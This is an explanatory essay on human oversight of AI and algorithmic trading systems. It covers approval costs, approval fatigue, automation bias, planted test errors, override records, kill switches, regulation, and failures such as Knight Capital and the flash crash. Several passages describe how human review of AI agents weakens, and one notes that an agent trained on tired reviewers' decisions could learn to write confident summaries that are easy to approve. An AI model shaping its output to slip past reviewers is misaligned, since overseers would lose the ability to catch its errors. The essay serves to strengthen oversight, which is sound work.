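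For a $2 million trade, the review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $200. It costs $10 in time, $40 in delay and $79 in good trades refused, or $129 in all. For a $50,000 trade, it prevents a loss of $5 and costs $13. The daily totals look like this:

| What people approve before trading | Hours of review | Losses prevented | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 proposals | 33.3 | $5,900 | $7,500 | –$1,600 |
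| A random 40 | 3.3 | $590 | $750 | –$160 |
| The 20 above $1 million | 1.7 | $4,000 | $2,600 | +$1,400 |

Requiring approval for every trade prevents the most losses but costs more than it saves. The reviewer's time costs the same for every trade, while the other amounts grow with the trade's size, so the manager can calculate the size above which approval saves more than it costs. With these figures, that size is about $250,000.

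Random sampling stops few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how often the agent makes them. Reviewers can check the sample after the trades are made, which avoids the delay and the mistaken refusals. If they check 20 of the small trades each day, they will find about one error every two weeks at an error rate of 1 percent, and one every other day if the rate rises to 5 percent. Together with approving trades above $1 million, this takes 40 reviews a day, or three hours and twenty minutes.

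A threshold based on size needs a rule for adding trades together, because forty purchases of $50,000 in the machinery maker total $2 million even though none reaches the threshold on its own. A firm can also choose proposals for review by how sensitive they are. *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes a tool built by an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. The tool passed each action of a coding agent to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90 percent and sent anything sensitive to a person. At the same proportion, the investment manager would have 40 proposals a day to review. But the small model's classifications would determine which proposals count as routine, so people would have to check a sample of the ones it approved.

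Some faults show up only when a reviewer looks at several trades at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing it as a batch. A reviewer who approves forty companies one by one could easily miss that they all depend on the same customer, but would have a fair chance of noticing if given the whole list and a table of major customers.

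The calculation is most sensitive to *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If *c* falls below about 32 percent, approval costs more than the losses it prevents, even for the $2 million trades. A client or regulator may still require approval.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In one large test, reviewers caught far less than 32 percent of dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. If the investment manager's reviewers caught 13.6 percent of errors, checking a $2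 million trade would cost $129 and prevent a loss of $54.

Anthropic published these figures in support of a product that replaces most such approvals with automatic checks. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The decline during the session may also have more than one cause, since testers who approve requests without reading them reach fifty sooner. A portfolio manager who answers to a client should do better than 13.6 percent, but nobody should assume 50 percent without measuring it.

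Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but only 61 percent of the agent's plans. This gap is consistent with people thinking harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones, but it doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly. Most commands are harmless, and some users probably reject a plan because they want something else.

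Approving a plan does not ensure that the system will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described. If the investment committee approves a plan to buy forty companies, a person or program still has to compare the orders with the plan.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It differs from fatigue, which can make a reviewer miss an error in anybody's work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer makes the first by approving a purchase that rests on a misread profit figure. She makes the second if the agent's memo leaves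 out a lawsuit against the machinery maker and she doesn't look for one. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing in the proposal points to the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. If investment software lets reviewers approve a trade with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse it, they will probably approve some trades just to save time. The manager could require a sentence of explanation for both decisions.

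It is less clear how far these results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. Studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that much of the effect comes from participants who have no reason to check the system's answers.

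*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that participants from West Point, the US military academy, were less likely than members of the public to follow wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. The academy both selects and trains its students, so either could explain the difference.

Investment professionals have more reason to check a system's proposals than online workers in experiments do, but they also see the same kind of proposal every day for years, a condition few experiments reproduce. A missed error may also have little effect on them, because the client bears the loss and it may take months to appear.

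### Whether automation wears away skill

Reviewers could also become worse at finding errors because they no longer do the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about chemical plants and aircraft. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be an inexperienced one when he has to take over. An emergency also demands more skill than ordinary running.

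Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for at most about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A trader who follows the 50,000-share order all day therefore needs an alarm for unusual prices. An investment committee that meets once a month doesn't have this problem, but its members can still lose the knowledge they need to question a proposal.

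Her most awkward point for investors is that if a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person who has to judge whether those decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task". This is a strong argument against asking a committee to second-guess a well-tested execution algorithm, but a weaker one when the check doesn't require better judgement than the system's. A junior analyst can see that an agent has read the wrong column of a table, even if she couldn't have picked the forty companies herself.

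Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, so the strength of the claim depends on the experiments it cites, and some of these have little to do with oversight. One found lower connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from checking someone else's trades.

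A study of Polish doctors comes closer, because it measured how well people worked without AI after it had been introduced. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection system. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

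A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three periods. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the difference between the first and last periods disappeared after adjusting for the kinds of patients they saw. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups.

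The Norwegian result is inconclusive. The AI hadn't measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. Both studies lasted a few years at most, and the doctors in them still did every examination by hand. A portfolio manager who approves an agent's research for ten years gets far less practice than they did. It would be reasonable to expect her to lose some skill, but that is a guess about investing based on thin evidence from medicine.

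### Keeping approval honest

The most promising remedy, though also the most laborious, is for the reviewer to write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. For the machinery maker, the reviewer would get the accounts and the price, estimate next year's profit, and write down whether she would buy. She would then open the agent's memo.

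Deciding first might lengthen each review from five minutes to twenty, which would add $30 to its cost. If it raised the share of errors caught from 30 to 50 percent, it would prevent another $80 of losses on a $2 million trade, but only $2 on a $50,000 trade. It is therefore worth trying for the twenty large proposals, but not for the rest.

Longer explanations from the agent may not improve the review. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A polished two-page case for the machinery maker could therefore make the reviewer less careful. Showing each figure beside the line of the accounts it came from would help her more.

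The manager can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. Airport security does this with baggage scanners, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for agents. The manager might add two faulty proposals a week, one that uses last year's profit and another with a price in the wrong currency. This would give about fifty tests in six months. If reviewers catch half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 50 percent from 32 percent, the rate below which approval costs more than it saves.

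Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The manager can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that some errors are deliberate, revealing each one right after the reviewer's decision, and leaving them out of the agent's record. It must also ensure that approving a proposal with a deliberate error can't send a real order.

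Planted errors help trustees interpret the refusal rate, which they often see and can easily misread. If reviewers refused 8 percent of proposals last year and 2 percent this year, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have given up. A steady catch rate for planted errors supports the first explanation, and a falling one supports the second. The distinction matters even more if the supplier trains the agent on the reviewers' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers could then teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

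Review time is another warning sign, particularly if reviewers spend no longer on a $2 million trade than on a $50,000 one. But staff who know the manager measures their time can leave a proposal open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approval.

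### When a person improves on the machine

Better attention is useful only if the reviewer's judgement improves the decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short in decision-making tasks and showed more promise in creating content. They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

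This comparison is demanding, because a team can beat people working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. But it suits a fund that could let the agent trade without approval. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews. The AI was right 73 percent of the time by itself, and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

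Human overrides can make an AI's decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI judges 100 cases and gets 73 right, and a person reverses 20 of its answers at random. On average, the person corrects about five wrong answers and spoils about 15 right ones, so the score drops to about 63. When there are only two possible answers, reversals help only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. A reviewer therefore needs to be good at recognising where the AI fails, even if she isn't better than it overall.

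The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library, so the AI systems in them are old. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, the same pattern would count against a human veto in more cases. But researchers can run such experiments only on tasks with answers they can score, and they cannot score a ten-year asset allocation in a laboratory.

Professional forecasters of share returns provide closer evidence. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst to predict returns over the next twelve months and compared it with human analysts' forecasts for the same companies at the same time. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), the AI did better in 54.5 percent of cases from 2001 to 2018, a narrow lead. When the researchers adjusted the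 analysts' forecasts for biases caused by their incentives and psychology, the human share of wins rose by only about one percentage point.

The AI did better than people when a company published large amounts of clear information. People did better with companies that were in financial distress, faced fast-changing competition, or owed much of their value to things that don't appear clearly in accounts, such as research or a strong team. An analyst's disagreement with the agent therefore deserves more weight when it concerns a struggling software company than a large, well-documented manufacturer.

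Cao and colleagues also tested a combined model, which took the analysts' forecasts as additional data and learned how much weight to give them. It beat the AI alone, and avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 percent of the AI's. No analyst in the study reviewed or overruled the AI, although headlines about people and machines working together can give that impression.

Averaging has an advantage over a veto that simple mathematics can explain. If two forecasts have the same typical error σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the typical error of their average is

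σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for their average is 0.87σ. This is 13 percent less than for either forecast alone, and nobody has to know which one is better. An override gives up that advantage because it uses only one side's opinion. The pension fund's manager could instead average the agent's forecasts with those that reviewers write down before they open the agent's memo. If the reviewer expects the machinery maker to return 4 percent and the agent expects 10, the manager can use 7 percent and check whether the purchase still makes sense. After collecting a few hundred pairs of forecasts, the manager can replace the equal weights with weights based on accuracy.

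### Losing faith after a loss

People who see a machine make mistakes often stop using it, even if they are worse at the task themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in 2015 in experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In one task, participants forecast how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers later found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

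Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Operators want to use their skills, and those who never take control can't be sure they still can, so she didn't attribute the behavior to an irrational dislike of machines. A fund's named portfolio manager may feel much the same about a strategy run by somebody else's software.

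Even a good investment system often gives its owners reason to doubt it. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 falls short of the risk-free rate in about 31 percent of years, and has about a one in forty chance of going ten years without such a year. Trustees who drop any system after its first bad year will almost certainly end up dropping every good one.

The fund should still allow overrides, because a system can go wrong in ways that justify a person's unease, and automatic loss limits will catch only some of them. But the trustees can refuse to accept a loss as a sufficient reason. Someone who wants to override the system then has to identify another problem, one that could have existed even if the system were making money.

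### Reasons that justify an override

The clearest reason to override a system's decision is that the system lacks a relevant fact. Say the machinery maker earns $4 a share and trades at $40, or 10 times its profit. It then announces that its largest customer is leaving, and the price falls to $30. An agent that still uses the old profit figure calculates that the shares trade at 7.5 times profit and proposes buying more. But if profit is going to fall to $2.50 a share, the shares trade at 12 times expected profit, which makes them more expensive relative to profit than before the announcement.

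The reviewer should first give the agent the announcement and run it again. If the agent now withdraws the proposal, she doesn't need an override, and the manager has found a fault in a data feed that probably affects other companies too. If it still recommends buying, she has to explain what it gets wrong about a fact it now has, which is rightly a harder case to make.

Some knowledge can't be put into the system, or can't be put in soon enough. The trustees may be negotiating a transfer that will take $100 million out of the fund next month, so the fund shouldn't buy shares that take weeks to sell. An analyst who has followed a company's managers for fifteen years may think that the new chief executive will abandon the strategy on which the agent's forecast depends. The study by Cao and colleagues gives some support for relying on her judgment, although it covers forecasts rather than vetoes.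 If she has confidential information from inside the company, she should take it to the compliance department and not use it in an override, because trading on it may be illegal.

A changed market is a weaker reason to override the system unless the person can say what has changed. "This market feels dangerous" could justify an override in almost any month. The manager can check a more specific claim, such as "The strategy assumes that last year's profits predict next year's, and the new export tariff breaks that link," by looking at whether the agent's profit forecasts have become less accurate. Across 2,000 companies, a fall from 60 to 50 percent of forecasts correct is nine times the standard error. Companies' results move together, so the real uncertainty is larger, but such a fall would still be much harder to attribute to luck than one losing quarter.

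Better still, the trustees can name such signs when they adopt the strategy, by writing down three or four things it depends on, how they will measure each one, and what they will do if it fails. A trustee watching the fund lose $5 million a week will find it hard to devise a fair test.

The fund should also limit what a person can do with an override. Blocking the machinery maker leaves $2 million in cash or in an index fund, and the manager can reverse the decision next week. Buying a company that the agent has rejected is a new investment decision and should be subject to the same limits and approvals as any other. A reviewer who has doubts but can't prove them could halve the purchase, which would halve the cost of being wrong. Later work by Dietvorst and colleagues also suggests that people who can make modest adjustments to a system are less likely to abandon it.

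### Recording and scoring overrides

A person overriding the system should write down her reason before the override takes effect. Otherwise, she is likely to remember being surer of her decision if the shares later fall than if they rise. In an emergency, she can pause the system first and write one sentence straight afterwards. Someone else should be able to read the entry a year later and tell whether the reason turned out to be true.

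For an override of the $2 million purchase, the record could contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system would have done | Buy 50,000 shares at $40 |
| What the person did instead | Put the $2 million in an index fund |
| Reason, written beforehand | The new chief executive will cut research spending within six months |
| Why the system couldn't take this into account | It has no data on her record at her previous company |
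| Type of reason | Judgement about managers |
| Confidence | 70 percent |
| Date for checking the reason | Next half-year accounts |
| Dates for comparing returns | After six months, one year and three years |

The manager then keeps a shadow portfolio, a simulation of what the system would have held without any overrides. This comparison is possible because a share has a public price whether or not the fund bought it, whereas a doctor can't observe how a patient would have fared under another treatment. The manager still has to estimate trading costs, and the system must keep managing the shadow holdings, because it might have sold them after two months.

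If the machinery maker rises from $40 to $43 over six months, a gain of 7.5 percent, and the index fund gains 4 percent, the override has cost the client 3.5 percent of $2 million, or $70,000, before trading costs. This loss is very weak evidence about whether the override was a good decision. Suppose overrides help by an average of 3 percent over six months, but individual results vary by 20 percent. The manager then needs (2 × 20 / 3)², or about 178 overrides, to tell this benefit from luck, by the same reasoning that applies to a strategy's returns. The manager needs more if many of the overrides concern the same industry or the same month.

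A manager with several dozen clients might collect that many overrides in a year or two. It should sort them by type of reason, since people could be good at spotting missing facts and bad at sensing when the whole market is about to fall. Sorting leaves fewer cases of each type and makes each result less certain, so the manager should first check whether the written reasons came true. If reviewers were 70 percent confident in each of fifty predictions and only twenty came true, the manager can learn that they are overconfident long before it could tell from returns.

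Bonuses should not depend directly on the scores. A reviewer who loses pay when an override turns out badly, but not when an approval does, will stop overriding. To keep the comparison fair, the manager should also score a sample of approved trades against the forecasts reviewers wrote beforehand, including trades that a reviewer approved despite disagreeing with the agent.

The trustees decide on asset allocation too rarely to learn much about their own overrides from such scores. They can still ask somebody who took no part in the decision to argue the system's side before they vote, and compare each written reason with later events.

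## Monitoring a running system and stopping it

An override changes only one decision, so if the system itself is faulty, somebody has to stop it. Because a fast system can do great damage before anyone understands what is wrong, firms use automatic controls alongside human monitors.

### Controls on a live system

In the machinery maker example, the system sends an order for 50,000 shares to the market in slices of 200. A separate program first checks each slice against pre-trade limits, such as a price collar and a cap of 50,000 shares on the total. While the order runs, a trader and a risk officer monitor it in real time on a screen that sounds an alarm at unusual activity. If something goes wrong, either of them can use a kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. The exchange has its own control, the circuit breaker, which suspends trading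 for everyone after an unusually large price move.

In the United States, the main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The EU's technical standard, RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017). The UK has kept a version of it.

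| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, fall outside price or size limits, or look like duplicates | Price collars; caps on the value and size of an order and on the number of messages; a cap on repeated executions |
| Real-time monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function; alerts within five seconds |
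| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Not mentioned | An alert when the firm's algorithm triggers one |

The US rule leaves more of the design to the broker, whose chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. RTS 6 is more specific about people's roles. The risk staff who watch an algorithm can't report to its trader. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. A firm may override a block on an order only in exceptional cases and only for that trade, after the risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

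ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU markets regulator's answer to a question about RTS 6, allows a kill switch to be a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. But cancelling orders isn't enough if the algorithm is still running, because it could replace them a second later. RTS 6 covers shutting down the algorithm in a separate article, so a firm should test the two steps together.

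According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any single parameter of the order, even where people intervene. Having a committee approve every purchase therefore does not exempt a firm from these rules. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades is an exception.

The pension fund can't rely on its broker's limits alone. They protect the broker and the market, and the broker may never have seen the fund's mandate. The broker might accept a $40 million order from a client with $1 billion, even though the trustees' cap is $20 million per company.

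Limits must also block orders, not just warn about them. A warning that a trader can dismiss is another approval request, and people approve too many of those without reading them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the trader could dismiss other warnings in a pop-up box, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Nordic share prices fell sharply. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024 as a follow-up to that crash. ESMA (2026) then issued guidance on areas where national supervisors had diverged, including these controls.

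### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after installing software incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part and to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.

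Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. This made no difference for seven years, because nobody used Power Peg.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer counted what it had already traded.

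The faulty code received 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading, though Knight still held the positions when the trading stopped.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

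Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. At the average pace, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately, faster than a person could. Even if an alert had arrived within the five seconds that RTS 6 later required, Knight would have lost about $850,000 before anyone saw it, and another $10 million if that person then took a minute to act.

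Knight's technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so Power Peg began handling new orders there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting SMARS before looking for the cause would have been safer, since a broker loses far less by missing an hour of trading than Knight lost by staying connected.

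Knight had a price collar, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, as these were. It would also have let through any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The pension fund's cap of 50,000 shares on its order serves the same purpose.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. It fixed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After a small failure, an overseer should ask for a review of other systems that could fail in a similar way, even if the manager has repaired the original fault.

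### The flash crash of May 2010

Better controls inside Knight would probably have prevented most of its loss, but much of the harm in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 came from how different firms' systems reacted to one another. Staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in a joint report later that year.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined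 holdings by only about 200. High volume normally suggests that a market can absorb more selling, but here the firms were repeatedly trading the same contracts among themselves.

The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms that usually stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed so many buyers that some shares traded at a cent, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by over 60 percent from those moments earlier.

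A circuit breaker on the futures exchange stopped trading in the index contract for five seconds shortly after 2:45. The contract's price then steadied and recovered, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The causes remain disputed. The exchange pointed out that the fund company's orders made up less than 9 percent of volume while it was selling. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been active that day, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. Whether or not the fund company's orders caused the fall, someone watching its algorithm would have seen it following its instructions.

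Only the exchange can pause trading for everyone at once. US exchanges now suspend trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. They halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, halt it again at 13 percent, and close it for the day at 20 percent. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have mechanisms for managing volatility.

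Circuit breakers can also cause selling, because investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended the mechanism.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch removes most of the danger for a firm that holds few positions. But if Knight had used one at the end of the 45 minutes, it would still have had $6.65 billion of positions to unwind. The pension fund always holds about $1 billion of investments, and stopping its orders doesn't change their risk.

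A stop can leave the fund with a portfolio that nobody chose. Suppose the trustees are moving $50 million from bonds to shares, and someone stops the system after it has sold all the bonds but bought only $20 million of shares. The other $30 million sits in cash. If shares rise 5 percent before trading resumes, the fund misses a gain of $1.5 million. The fund therefore needs a plan for unfinished trades, such as having a person complete the purchases through a different broker. RTS 6 similarly requires the firms it covers to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test these plans every year.

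If the trustees want to get rid of the positions themselves, the selling moves prices against them. The square-root rule, used earlier to compare a small order with a large one, gives an estimate of this market impact:

*I* = *Y* × σ × √(*Q* / *V*)

Here *I* is the percentage by which the sale moves the price, σ is the share's daily volatility, *Q* is the amount sold and *V* is the amount that normally trades in a day. *Y* is a constant, usually close to 1. The rule describes a pattern that researchers have found in many markets, but it becomes unreliable in a panic.

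Suppose the fund holds $20 million of one company, the most its mandate allows. About $80 million of the shares trade each day, and their daily volatility is 2 percent. Selling the holding lowers the price by 2 × √(20/80), or 1 percent. The first shares sell at better prices than the last, so the average cost is about two-thirds of that, or $133,000. The fund can afford this for one holding, but a manager who panics and sells dozens will pay such a cost on each, and again to buy them back if the alarm was false.

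The fund could instead sell index futures, which reduces its exposure to the market within minutes and lets it sell the shares slowly or keep them. This is usually cheaper, but it doesn't protect the fund if its shares do worse than the index. The seller in the flash crash was also hedging with futures, so orders to sell futures need a price limit too.

### The losses of August 2007

The $133,000 estimate assumes that the fund sells alone. If ten funds each hold $20 million of the same company and sell at the same time, they sell $200 million in total and the price falls by about 3.2 percent. Each fund's risk officer would have correctly calculated 1 percent from the positions they could see.

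Many quantitative share funds suffered their worst losses ever between Tuesday and Thursday of the second week of August 2007, although the market as a whole rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short those rated badly, so they had expected to lose little in a falling market.

Khandani and Lo investigated the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which bought recent losers and sold recent winners. It lost almost 7 percent over the three days and regained almost 6 percent on the Friday. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their positions would have lost several times as much.

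They argue that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and had to reduce their positions, which moved prices further. This is an inference from prices, but the quick recovery supports it, since bad news about the companies would not have reversed by Friday.

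This could happen without anyone at the affected funds making a mistake. Their systems followed their rules, and the loss limits worked as designed. A fund that sold on Thursday locked in a loss that would have mostly disappeared a day later.

### How many good strategies a loss limit removes

Even when no other fund is selling, a loss limit will often stop a strategy worth continuing. The earlier strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 (5 percent a year above the risk-free rate, with volatility of 10 percent). Suppose the trustees stop it if it ever falls 10 percent below its starting value, measured relative to cash.

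A standard way to model this is Brownian motion with drift. The strategy's value rises steadily by its average return, while random movements push it up and down. These movements are independent of one another, and their typical size grows with the square root of time. If μ is the average return, σ the volatility and *a* the loss limit, the chance of reaching the limit within *T* years is

*P* = Φ((–*a* – μ*T*) / (σ√*T*)) + e^(–2μ*a*/σ²) × Φ((–*a* + μ*T*) / (σ√*T*))

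where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. With μ = 0.05, σ = 0.10, *a* = 0.10 and *T* = 5, this gives 0.059 + 0.368 × 0.749, or about 33 percent. One good strategy in three reaches the limit.

A strategy with no skill (μ = 0) has about a 65 percent chance of touching the 10 percent loss limit at some point in the five years. Its chance of being more than 10 percent down at the end is just under 33 percent. For every path that touches the limit and ends below it, an equally likely path touches the limit and ends above it, so the chance of touching the limit is twice the chance of ending below it.

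Moving the limit doesn't solve the problem:

| Loss that stops the strategy | Good strategies stopped within five years | No-skill strategies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 58 percent | 82 percent |
| 10 percent | 33 percent | 65 percent |
| 15 percent | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 37 percent |

A tight limit removes most of the good strategies, while a loose one keeps most of the bad ones. If a manager starts with 10 good strategies and 90 with no skill, a 10 percent limit leaves about 7 good ones and 31 with no skill after five years. The limit raises the proportion of good strategies, but it can't replace testing.

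Many firms measure the loss from the highest value reached instead of from the start, which is much stricter. In the same model, the good strategy first falls 10 percent below its peak after about 17 months on average, and the strategy with no skill does so after 12 months. Such a limit will eventually stop almost every strategy and does little to distinguish good ones from bad ones. Real returns also jump, unlike those in the model, so a fund that starts selling at a loss of 10 percent may have lost 13 percent by the time it finishes.

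Loss limits are still useful because they cap how much the fund can lose to a system that doesn't work. When a strategy reaches its limit, the speed of the loss is a better clue to the cause than its size. With yearly volatility of 10 percent, a typical daily move is about 0.6 percent. A loss of 4 percent in one day is more than six times that, which suggests a software fault or a market crisis. A loss of 10 percent spread over eighteen months is ordinary bad luck for a good strategy, and the fund has time to discuss it.

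The pension fund could therefore attach different responses to different events. For the agent that picks shares, whose results vary around the index by about 5 percent a year, the plan might look like this:

| Event | Automatic response | Who can restart the system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders exceed the approved purchase | Cancel open orders and block new ones | Head of trading and a risk officer together |
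| A price feed stops updating | Block new proposals and trades | Risk officer |
| The shares lose 2 percentage points more than the index in a day | Block new purchases, keep the holdings | Manager's risk committee |
| The shares trail the index by 10 percentage points | Block increases in the agent's budget; review within a month | Trustees |

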